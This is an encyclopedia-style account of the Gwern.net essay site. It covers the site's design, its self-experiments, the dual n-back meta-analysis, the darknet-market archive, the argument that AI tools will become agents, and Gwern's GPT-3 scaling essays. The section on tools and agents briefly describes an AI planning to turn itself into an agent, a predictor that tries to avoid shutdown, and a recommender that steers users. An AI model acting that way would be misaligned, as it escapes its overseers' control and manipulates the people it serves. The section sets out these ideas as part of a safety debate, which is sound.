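# Gwern.net from 2010 to 2026: a pseudonymous essay site and the scaling hypothesis

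## The site and its early work, 2010 to 2015

Gwern.net, online since October 2010, is a personal website of long, heavily referenced essays by a writer who uses the pseudonym Gwern Branwen. Its subjects include statistics, psychology, self-experiments, poetry, programming, anime and online drug markets, but it is now known mainly for its essays about artificial intelligence. The most famous is "The Scaling Hypothesis" of 2020, in which Gwern argued that simple neural networks would become generally intelligent once they were large enough and trained on enough varied data. In the 2024 interview *Gwern*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counted him among the very few people outside OpenAI who had a detailed theory of AI progress at that time.

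Patel also asked what people underrate about anonymity. Gwern answered that readers cannot assign an unknown author to a niche and dismiss the work without reading at least some of it. Because he had written about illegal markets, he was also glad that nobody could mail heroin to his home and then call the police. To protect Gwern's anonymity, Patel had a friend voice his answers over an avatar.

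Gwern wrote for Wikipedia before he started the site, and he says he learned everything he knows about writing there. He left gradually, as editors grew quicker to delete long, detailed contributions and he became more interested in writing persuasive essays, which an encyclopedia does not publish. In *About This Website*, Gwern dates the repository that holds the site's source texts to 26 September 2008, when it already contained older material. Hosting at the present address began in October 2010. The first version ran on Gitit, a wiki program that stored every page edit as a separate revision. Gwern found this stifling, began editing the files directly, and eventually noticed that he was using only the finished pages. He moved to Hakyll, a program that turns a folder of text files into static pages, which a server can send without assembling them for each visitor.

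### Long Content

The plain files suited a plan to keep the site running for about sixty years. Gwern calls most blog posts "the triumph of the hare over the tortoise", read by a few people on a weekday and never again. His alternative, which he calls Long Content, is pages that an author keeps online and revises for decades. He says starting a piece of work is the painful part, so he recommends never starting and instead keeping perpetual drafts to adjust from time to time. His notes on the television series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* grew out of discussions that go back to 2004, and he guessed that he might finish them by 2020.

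A page that lasts for decades will outlive most of the pages it links to, so Gwern sent copies of his own pages and almost every externally linked page to public web archives. The site later began keeping its own copies of most linked pages. He also placed his writing in the public domain under the CC-0 licence, which lets anyone copy it and makes it more likely that a copy will survive.

Gwern wanted his pages to become more valuable with age, not just to be preserved, so he wanted them to carry predictions like those he registered on PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts. His interpretation of *Evangelion*, for example, had implications for films that had not yet come out, so the films would test it. Each page also has a confidence tag, which rates how likely its main ideas are to be right on an eight-step scale from "certain" to "impossible". A separate tag rates importance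 from 0 to 10. A page can rate low on confidence and high on importance, because an unlikely idea may deserve an essay if the stakes are high enough. Gwern gives evolutionary pressure towards autonomous AI as an example of a 10 and a small nootropics self-experiment as an example of a 0 or 1.

Constant revision makes old forecasts harder to check. The current text may differ from what readers saw ten years ago, and each essay has a single confidence tag for all its claims. Gwern keeps the full revision history, but he took down the public repository of the site's texts, which had brought him no useful contributions. An outsider who wants an earlier version has to look for it in a web archive or rely on a dated prediction.

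Gwern saw that it was odd to plan for 2070 while expecting that AI or another technology might transform the world first. He called the essays a hedge. If the most ambitious forecasts came true by about 2050, much of his writing would be moot, but he would enjoy the benefits. If they failed, he would still have the writing.

The site's layout is designed for long pages. In *Design Of This Website*, Gwern calls the main idea "semantic zoom", meaning that a reader can stop at the title or the summary, skim the headings, or open collapsed sections and pop-up previews of the sources. Said Achmiz has developed much of this since 2017. Gwern tested some features on his readers. He compared pages with and without banner advertisements, and removed the advertisements permanently because he estimated that they greatly reduced traffic.

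Between 2010 and 2020 the site drew 7.98 million pageviews from about 3.8 million users. It usually had 50,000 to 100,000 pageviews a month, with spikes when large forums linked to it. By November 2022 its source texts contained more than 4.38 million words in over 443 files.

### Spaced repetition and self-experiments

One of the earliest long pages, which *‘nootropic’ directory* dates to 2009, is about spaced repetition, a study method in which a learner reviews a fact at growing intervals, ideally shortly before forgetting it. A few reviews can then keep the fact in memory for years. Gwern uses a flashcard program called Mnemosyne for the quotations and facts he most wants to remember. Because he graded his recall on every card, the daily reviews also gave him a running measure of his memory that he could compare across experiments. He told Patel that maintaining the site works like spaced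 repetition, since checking the formatting of an old page makes him reread it.

Many of those experiments concerned nootropics, substances that people take in the hope of thinking better. The magnesium trials are a good example because their result surprised him. Magnesium is a dietary mineral. Many people get less than the recommended amount, and users of supplements report better mood and sleep. In an earlier trial, Gwern's days had been better when he took magnesium, but he had known when he was taking it.

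*Magnesium Self-Experiments* describes the stricter test. From August 2013 to May 2014, Gwern took capsules in blocks of about a week without knowing whether a block contained magnesium or a placebo, and he rated his mood and productivity each day from 1 to 5. A simulation beforehand had suggested that 200 days would give him a 71% chance of detecting an effect as large as the earlier one, and he collected 208 usable days. His ratings averaged about 0.25 points lower on magnesium than on placebo. He had expected a benefit of almost exactly that size.

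He first suspected that he had swapped the capsules. But he had twice accidentally unblinded himself by finding leftover rice-filled pills among the placebos, and they would not have been there if he had mixed up the containers. He then reread the label and found that he had mistaken the weight of the whole compound for the weight of the magnesium in it. The early blocks had supplied about 130 mg of magnesium a day and the later ones about 800 mg, twice the recommended intake. His ratings had risen at first and then fallen, which would fit a deficiency that turned into an overdose. But he noticed that pattern only after plotting the data, and the test for it was not statistically significant.

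A second trial, from August 2014 to November 2016, used a much lower dose and blocks of roughly a month. Ratings were again lower on magnesium, by about 0.07 points. That difference was not significant by itself, but the probability of harm was about 95% in a Bayesian model, and the estimated harm per milligram was close to that of the first trial. If overdose were the whole explanation, the low dose should have removed the harm. Gwern modelled how magnesium might build up in the body, but the model fitted no better than a straight line, and the cause remained unknown. He judged the finding worthless for his own decisions, since he would not have taken magnesium anyway.

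The first trial's result is less certain than its p-value of 0.0002 suggests, because the main regression treated each day as an independent observation. The capsules changed only about once a week, and neighbouring days tend to resemble each other. The analysis of the second trial accounted for this dependence.

Gwern describes a deeper limit of single-subject experiments in *LSD microdosing RCT*. Such a trial may show reliably what happened to one person without showing whether the same would happen to anyone else. From September 2012 to March 2013, he ran a blinded trial on himself of doses too small to cause hallucinations, which enthusiasts credited with better mood and creativity. He found no significant benefit. His data alone could not show whether this was true of other people, but larger studies later found similar results. In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic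 microdosing*, Szigeti and colleagues had 191 volunteers follow a procedure at home that hid from them whether they were taking the drug or a placebo. Both groups improved over four weeks, with no significant difference between them. Small differences did appear on the day of a dose, which the researchers attributed to participants who guessed correctly what they had taken. A laboratory trial, *Repeated low doses of LSD in healthy adults*, also found negligible changes in mood and cognition.

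Single-subject trials also help to correct a biased record, because people who try a supplement and feel nothing seldom write about it. When gwern posted another set of weak results to the forum LessWrong, in *ZMA sleep self-experiment (inconclusive but suggestive of benefits)*, a reader praised him for publishing negative findings and suggested treating him as an unbiased sample. Gwern replied that he had put off the write-ups for years because inconclusive results take a lot of work for little reward. Until he posted them, his results were missing from the record too.

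### The dual n-back meta-analysis

Pooling other people's experiments avoids the problem of relying on a single subject. In the dual n-back task, a player sees a sequence of positions and hears a sequence of sounds, and must notice when either matches the one a set number of steps earlier. In 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice at this task raised scores on an intelligence test. This would be extraordinary if true, because almost all attempts to raise adult intelligence over the previous century had failed. Other laboratories got conflicting results. Gwern began an FAQ on the subject in March 2009 and a meta-analysis in early 2012, and kept adding studies up to 2016.

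Gwern's *Dual n-Back Meta-Analysis* covers 74 comparisons between trained and untrained groups. He expressed each as an effect size, *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. He combined them with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary from study to study. Where two training groups shared one control group, he divided the controls between them so that no participant counted twice. The overall effect was 0.35, or about five points on an ordinary IQ scale, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.46.

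Taken alone, that number looks like a success. Gwern then separated the studies by whether their control groups were passive, doing nothing between the two tests, or active, practising some other task. People in a passive group know that nobody expects them to improve, and they may try less hard on the second test.

| Control group | Effect size (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.49 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
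| Active | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.31 |

Most of the apparent gain came from the weaker design, and the better studies could not rule out an effect of zero. Gwern calculated that one trial would need more than 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, but the largest group in his table had 45. Even the small remaining effect might not be a gain in intelligence, because people who train on n-back may still expect more from their task than an active control group does from its own. Studies with more hours of training also did not report larger gains, contrary to what Jaeggi's original result suggested.

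Jaeggi and other researchers reached a more favorable conclusion in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies that found a small but significant gain. Gwern's pooled average is also significant, so they disagree about how far to trust such an average when passive controls inflate it. An earlier and broader review of memory training, by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme in 2013, supports his reading. It found an effect of 0.38 against untreated controls and 0.00 against treated ones.

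No journal vetted Gwern's review before he published it. He alone chose the studies, coded them and decided which test to use when a study had several. At one point he wrote that the active-control studies had the larger effect, when his own figures show the reverse. But he published the whole table of extracted data and explained the awkward coding choices study by study, so a sceptic can redo the analysis. Gwern told Patel that a writer working alone can be "arbitrarily wrong", and he dislikes it when admirers accept everything on the site without question.

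### The darknet-market archive

The site's first big hit was a page about Silk Road, an online market where people bought illegal drugs with the digital currency Bitcoin. Gwern had complained that press coverage was shallow and sensational, and someone commissioned him to do better. The page drew many visitors and led to a useful correspondence with Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University, who had spent months automatically copying Silk Road's pages and had published statistics on it. By Gwern's account, Christin wrote to correct some outdated figures. Gwern replied that scams seemed implausibly rare in Christin's data, which relied on buyers' feedback, and suggested how the method could miss them. Christin checked his database and confirmed at least one very large omission and a probable general undercount.

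Police closed Silk Road in October 2013. Rival markets then appeared and collapsed in quick succession, and the evidence vanished with them. That December, Gwern began scraping every English-language market he could find, weekly and sometimes daily, and he published the collection in July 2015. *Darknet Market Archives (2013–2015)* counts about 89 markets and more than 37 related forums in some 43.6 million files, which take up 50 gigabytes compressed and about 1.6 terabytes unpacked. Other people contributed some of the material, and the recommended citation lists Christin as second author.

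The problem the two men had discussed affects the whole archive. When a market bans a fraudulent seller, the seller's listings and feedback disappear, and few cheated buyers revise an early good rating. A later copy of the market therefore makes its sellers look more honest than they were. Connections also fail and sites go offline partway through a scrape. Gwern warns that a scrape gives at best a lower bound on what a market contained, and suggests comparing the number of downloaded listings with the totals the market displayed.

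Motherboard reported the release as a gain for journalists and researchers who had been left without data when markets closed. Scholars have used the data widely to study police crackdowns, drug prices, sellers' reputations and the identification of authors from their writing style, and Gwern's *‘DNM Archives’ directory* lists new papers as late as 2026. *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014–2015)* (2023), which is independent of Gwern, calls the collection comprehensive, though it counts 99 markets where Gwern counts about 89. Of the three projects, this one requires the least trust in Gwern's judgement, because other people can analyse the raw files themselves.

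### Terms used in the essays on AI

Gwern's later essays on AI assume some technical vocabulary. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training process tunes on data. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions, receives a score as its reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score higher.

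## The 2016 argument that AI tools will become agents

Gwern's 2016 essay on AI safety, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people cannot have the benefits of a very capable AI without letting it act. It replies to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected such an AI to have a utility function, a score it would try to maximize, and wanted to ensure that the score matched human values. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the institute had ignored a safer design. The post appeared on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, though Gwern's essay mistakenly dates it to May 2013. Karnofsky had discussed the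 idea at greater length a year earlier, in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the transcript of a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute.

His example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another. The program isn't designed to bring about any particular journey, so it has no incentive to trick the driver.

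In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Where programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step, and Karnofsky believed that they could do so in nearly all existing software. He thought a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI.

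Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. If a tool needed more data, it could report what to collect and why, and its programmers could gradually drop human review for kinds of collection that had proved safe. To the objection that someone might still build an agent to gain power before anyone else, he replied that such a person would also ignore theories of safe AI, so security measures were needed to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

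In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The AI is the most powerful of those resources, so Armstrong argues that the best plan for almost any goal is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". Telling the tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not help, because the suggestion is the dangerous part. One commenter objected that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is true of a route finder, which cannot include itself in its plans, but Armstrong's argument requires a much broader planner. A defender of the argument in the same discussion granted that nobody yet knew how far it extended beyond toy cases.

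By September 2016 Karnofsky had lost some of his confidence in tools. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction was probably why AI experts were unworried, but had since found that they did not use the argument. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, adds a technical reason. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

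### The human as a bottleneck

The "want" in Gwern's title is a figure of speech for the pressure on people who build and buy AI to turn tools into agents, so his argument does not require a tool that schemes. The pressure begins with the need for a human to approve each action.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If the human takes a share *h* of the total time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). This factor never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Here *h* is 0.5, so even an infinitely fast program would only double the overall speed.

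The human also slows the process by a larger factor as the machine gets faster. Suppose a decision takes ten seconds, nine for the machine and one for the person who approves it. Removing the person raises output by only 11% (Gwern gives 10%, a small error). If engineers make the machine a hundred times faster, its part takes 0.09 seconds and the whole decision takes 1.09, so removing the person makes the process about twelve times faster. A company then has a strong reason to automate the approval.

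The law is only about speed, and many decisions can wait. Few hospitals would lose patients to a competitor because a doctor spent a minute checking a diagnosis. Gwern therefore extends the argument to mistakes. His main example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among the moves the program suggested. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings. People who only supervise also lose the skill they would need to correct the machine, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions.

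Chess is a favourable case for this argument. Every game has a clear result and losing one harms nobody, so players could learn at little risk when their own judgement had become a handicap. A bank or an army gets slower and less clear feedback, and may suffer serious harm before it learns the same thing.

Gwern's simplest economic point is that advice is usually a substitute for what the customer wants. He writes that people want to be at their destination without having driven there, rather than to get good directions. In a commercial example, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The researcher also said the new system could lead users "toward a different state",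 the kind of influence Karnofsky hoped tools would not have.

Gwern accepted that law, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to continue. He gave military drones as an example. The US military had promised to keep a human involved in decisions, but by 2019, he notes, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

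People can keep some control over a program without approving every action it takes. A trading firm, for example, can let a program buy and sell by itself within fixed limits, which removes the delay of waiting for approval. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong objection to Karnofsky's design, in which a person reviews each output, but a much weaker one to human control in general. Fixed limits can also fail. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned, as an example of how losses can mount before anyone understands the problem.

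### How choices improve learning

Gwern considered his second argument more important. He claimed that agents would also be better at answering questions, because learning and reasoning involve many choices, and a system that learns to make those choices well will outperform one that cannot.

Some of these choices occur within a single calculation. An attention mechanism lets a neural network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, so a translation program can return to the words that matter for the next one. Other networks choose how long to compute. Training slightly penalizes each extra step, so the network learns to finish early on easy problems and continue on hard ones. A network with an external memory can learn when to look something up.

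An algorithm can also make choices about training, such as which examples to train on next and how strongly to adjust the network after a mistake. It can also request new data. For example, a network that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn to answer "dog" every time, so the algorithm can request more photographs of cats.

A learner can need far fewer labels if it chooses which points to ask about. Suppose every point on a line is labeled "no" if it is to the left of an unknown boundary and "yes" if it is to the right. A learner that receives labels at random points needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining interval needs about ten, because each answer cuts the interval in half. For an allowed error of ε, the number of labels falls from the order of 1/ε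 to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern takes this result from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles.

Researchers also choose a network's design, such as the number of layers and how they connect, and Gwern saw no reason in principle why an algorithm could not search for the whole design. The outermost choices are which experiments to run in the world. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a dataset of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from. A robot that tries its best movement, sees what happened and tries a better one can eventually succeed. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which raised it from professional to superhuman strength and led it to positions that did not appear in the human games.

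Some of these examples count against Karnofsky more than others. A program can use attention and decide how long to compute while still only displaying a route, and these choices make it a better tool. Experiments are a real problem for his argument, because a program can often get useful data only by acting, and requiring people to review each new kind of data collection puts the slow human back into the learning process.

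Gwern denies that the line between inner and outer choices is sharp, and he argues from Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Drivers follow its directions, their driving changes the traffic, and their phones report the new traffic to Google. He assumes Google also tests variations on its users to increase use of the service. He therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. This is a fair criticism of the idea that advice doesn't affect the world. But if Google Maps counts as an agent, calling a system an agent tells us little about how dangerous it is.

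Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, in which case it is a tool. Let *T* be the set of possible tools, *A* the set of possible agents, and *V*(*x*) the performance of a system *x*. Since *T* is contained in *A*, the highest value of *V* in *A* is at least as high as the highest value in *T*.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible systems. Training may not find the best system, and a larger set is harder to search. Gwern recognises part of this problem, noting that an agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must give distant rewards enough weight to make exploration worthwhile. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. The inequality allows a tie, so it cannot show that agents are more intelligent.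 It also doesn't establish which systems people will use, because *V* measures only performance, and a buyer who also considers the risk of unsupervised mistakes may prefer the tool. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern lists as further reading, forecast that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### Prediction and imitation

Language models exposed a weakness in Gwern's second argument, which was that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps" because it can only make its best guess from a fixed dataset. GPT-3 and its successors acquired most of their abilities by predicting the text in a fixed dataset.

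In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak used this fact in an objection to Gwern. He accepted that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that humans need not always stay in the loop. But he argued that training on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He attributed 99.9% of the computation spent on building GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2022, to the part that predicts text, which he compared to a forklift. A light "adapter" then turned that part into a chatbot. On this view, a future agent would still get most of its intelligence from a very large tool.

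Barak's figure describes one generation of models, and developers can shift the balance by doing more reinforcement learning. A component's share of computation also does not measure its influence, since a small adapter may determine whether the system acts at all. The objection still seriously weakens the claim that tools must be less intelligent, but it does not affect the economic argument, because a powerful predictor is useful to anyone who wants to build an agent.

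Gwern disputes that such a predictor is merely a tool. He gives his reasons in "It From Byte", an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis* that bears directly on Barak's distinction without mentioning him. He argues that human text is largely a record of people who plan, act and pursue goals. A model that predicts it well must learn how such people behave, and a suitable prompt will then make it behave like one of them. He considers a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent to be an agent. GPT-3's role-playing had persuaded him that this danger was more than theoretical. He also cites SayCan, a system in which a language model plans how a robot should fetch a requested can of Coke, and the robot often succeeds.

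Gwern doubts that a network would be safe even if the human material were removed and it were trained only on data about, say, rivers or planets. Physicists often find it easier to treat a system as if it were seeking something. For example, one can predict a river's course by looking for the quickest way down, without following each drop of water. A network that had to model many different systems might learn this shortcut as a general method, and the method resembles reasoning about an agent. He admits that a model of Pluto's orbit alone would have no use for it, and that nobody can say how varied the data would have to be for a network to learn it. This part of the appendix is speculation, unlike the part about human text, which rests on behaviour that people had already seen.

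Gwern described GPT as an agent that only cares about playing roles. The pseudonymous AI researcher Janus disagreed in the essay *Simulators*, which the blog Astral Codex Ten dates to September 2022. Janus argued that GPT is a simulator, which can produce characters with goals while having none of its own, rather than an agent or a system for answering questions or following orders. Janus compared Gwern's description to calling physics an agent that only cares about following the laws of physics.

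Janus's main reason is that GPT learns from a fixed collection of text, so its outputs never affect what it sees next and the training gives it no reward for influencing anything. An agent that valued accurate prediction, by contrast, should try to make text more predictable, improve itself and avoid shutdown. Gwern embraced the comparison with physics and replied that the agent's-eye view is simpler and gives good predictions, as it does for the river. His reply is weaker than it looks, because he agrees that it would be a mistake to think the river really longs for the sea, and a description can be useful without implying that the system would resist interference.

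Gwern and Janus both accept that a predictor can produce goal-directed behaviour, which is enough to raise a problem for Karnofsky's proposal. If Janus is right, the danger depends on which characters a prompt calls up and what powers they receive, whereas Gwern's view implies that the model itself deserves some suspicion too.

### Agents on sale by 2026

Users soon supplied those powers. Gwern notes that people were using GPT-3 to drive web browsers almost as soon as OpenAI opened access to it in July 2020. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same kind of commercial explanation as Gwern for the laboratories' later efforts to build agents, which is that users want them and investors are excited about them. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce"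 that year.

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which Plus subscribers could use to browse websites and complete tasks on them. In Karnofsky's terms, it carries out the second step instead of displaying the result of the first.

Gwern was right about the direction of the market, but the accuracy of his forecast is harder to judge because the essay gives no dates or probabilities, and a pressure that "will always be there" is compatible with almost any speed of adoption. He has also kept revising the page, which now cites research as recent as 2022, so not everything in it is a forecast from 2016. Developers also took a different route from the one he emphasised. They first built strong predictors from static text, much as Barak describes, and then gave them the means to act.

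Some researchers still want to keep tools and agents separate. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and estimate how likely an answer is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. They suggest using it as a guard that would estimate the chance of an agent's next action causing harm and block the action if the chance is too high. Such a guard would be needed only if people run agents, as Gwern's economic argument predicts they will. The proposal also works only if developers can train a very powerful predictor without agency emerging inside it, a possibility Gwern disputes in "It From Byte".

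## The GPT-3 experiments and "The Scaling Hypothesis", 2019 to 2020

Gwern had generated text with neural networks since 2015, and his case for scaling drew heavily on how the results changed as the networks grew.

### Poems from GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only a version with 117 million. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019), Gwern describes fine-tuning this smaller version, which means training it further on a narrower body of text. He used about three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and the training took a few days on consumer graphics cards.

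The original model tended to drift from verse into prose, probably because its training data contained little poetry. The fine-tuned one kept to verse and often to a theme, though it could repeat itself. One sample ends with dozens of lines that only rearrange "love", "sorrow" and "passion". Later in 2019 Gwern repeated the work with larger versions, and he and Shawn Presser finally fine-tuned the full model.

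The blogger Scott Alexander had tried the small model, got no rhyme or metre from it, and concluded that a program that has never heard sound could not learn them. He withdrew that conclusion in *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry*, a March 2019 post on Slate Star Codex, because Gwern's version produced both.

### Prompting GPT-3

GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but about 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in total. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) reported that it could often perform a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives a model to continue, without any change to its parameters. They called this ability meta-learning. On a test of supplying the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76% right without examples and 86% after seeing some completed fill-in-the-blank exercises, which made it clear that the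 answer was a single word.

Gwern got access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and published his results in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020). He now wrote prompts instead of fine-tuning the model, and he described this as a new kind of programming. He would imagine that somebody had already written the text he wanted, then write its beginning. To get a simple summary of a passage, a user could write that a second grader had asked what it meant. The words "A new essay by Gwern Branwen" were enough to produce an imitation of his style.

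Literary parodies took more work, because GPT-3 kept switching to one-line reviews of famous novels. Gwern wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody himself, and the model then finished it and produced dozens more. He was proudest of his recreation of the verses of the Electronic Bard, a poetry machine in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*.

### What samples can show

Gwern's rule for such experiments was that samples can prove a model knows something, but not that it doesn't. A model is unlikely to write a good parody by luck, whereas a bad answer may only mean the user wrote a bad prompt. For example, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected questions that GPT-3 seemed unable to answer, but they had tested it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran a modified version. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly.

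Arithmetic also improved several-fold when users put commas in long numbers. GPT-3 processes text as tokens rather than individual characters. A token may be a letter, a whole word or several digits, and the commas probably helped by dividing the numbers more consistently.

Taken literally, the rule would excuse every failure, but in practice Gwern accepted a failure as real once people had tried many prompts and there was a plausible reason for it. For example, he predicted that no prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, because tokens hide how words are spelled and therefore how they sound. Many users tried to prove him wrong and got only common rhymes that the model had memorised. His GPT-2 poems had the same weakness, so Alexander's first impression had been partly right.

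The published samples were also the best ones, which makes a model look better than it is. Gwern roughly measured this selection by estimating how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing. He needed a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and about five with GPT-3. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but he was the only judge, and he had put much more effort into GPT-3's prompts, so the ratio reflects the user's skill as well as the model's.

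### The pretraining argument

Gwern's essay on GPT-3 first appeared in his newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and became "The Scaling Hypothesis", which he has continued to revise. In it, he admits that GPT-3 surprised him. He had thought that the returns to size were already shrinking and that models much beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its performance still followed the scaling trend. He concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be worth building, at a cost of perhaps $10 million to $100 million.

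The central argument explains why learning to predict text should produce intelligence. Gwern measures a model's error in bits per character. If the model gave probability *p* to the character that actually came next, its error on that character is −log₂ *p*. A program that guesses at random among the 256 possible values of a byte gives each a probability of 1/256, so its error is 8 bits. Gwern then follows the error down as training proceeds.

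| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words occur together | under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | about 2 |
| A few sentences that sound human | 1 to 2 |
| Human performance | about 0.7 |

The first steps reduce the error by whole bits and require no understanding. Later steps reduce it very little, even when they fix a mistake that is obvious to a reader. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that has not learned how names relate to gender gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit of error. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning the correct pronoun lowers the average error by only about 0.014 bits per character.

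Contradictions across a long passage, such as a character who dies and later speaks, are rarer still and affect the average even less. Once a model has learned everything easy, it can improve only by avoiding such errors. Gwern therefore expects the last fractions of a bit to depend on cause and effect, logic and people's intentions. He asks how anyone could say that a model did not understand if it predicted every text as well as a person does.

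Gwern says the figures are only illustrations, based on small networks he had watched learn one character at a time. GPT-3's measured error varied with the kind of text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, lists it as 0.62 bits per byte on one collection of web pages, already below Gwern's human figure. GPT-3 had trained on very similar pages, so memorisation may have helped. Its error was 0.80 on a collection of books and 1.37 on mathematics exercises.

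The low score on web pages also shows a gap in the argument. A model could match the human average by remembering names and stock phrases better than people do while still making mistakes in reasoning, because those mistakes affect the average so little. Gwern's conclusion requires a model that matches people on every passage, which matching their average does not establish.

### Why larger networks might generalise

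Even if low error requires understanding, training might not produce it. Gwern explains how it could by describing a large network as containing a huge number of sub-models, each a different way of predicting part of the data. Sub-models that memorise examples learn fastest and dominate early on, and if the dataset is small, they may be enough.

Addition shows how this can change. A network can probably store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space a general method of addition would need. But a dataset from the whole internet contains far more sums than that, so the memorised table has to keep growing, and eventually the general method is the simpler way to predict them. Gwern explains meta-learning similarly. When the training text contains countless slightly different tasks, a general ability to learn tasks takes less space than a separate solution for each.

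Experiments with video games fit this account. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. Gwern still offers the mechanism as a guess drawn from several competing lines of research. Even the smooth fall in error lacks an agreed explanation, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

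Gwern himself had doubted the pretraining argument because it felt too much like a magic trick. He worried that the necessary text might not exist, that the necessary network might be impossibly large, that the design might be incapable of abstraction, or that a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He had no theoretical answer to these doubts. GPT-3 changed his mind because it gained new abilities at a size that people could afford.

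He calls his conclusion the strong scaling hypothesis. On this view, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to handle that data. He attributes to DeepMind a "weak" hypothesis, in which general intelligence also needs enormous compute, but researchers must invent the right algorithm for each part of a mammalian brain and fit the parts together. GPT-3 supports the strong version because it gained abilities without a new design, but it could not rule out that some necessary part was missing.

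### Extrapolating the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its parameters, data and compute increase, and that the shape of the network matters little. Brown and colleagues extended the trend for compute by another factor of a hundred and saw at most a slight departure from it. Gwern took his formula from their results:

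*L* = 2.57 × *C*^−0.048

Here *L* is the loss per token and *C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With 1,000 times more compute, the loss would be 1.24. The exponent is so small that every thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 28%.

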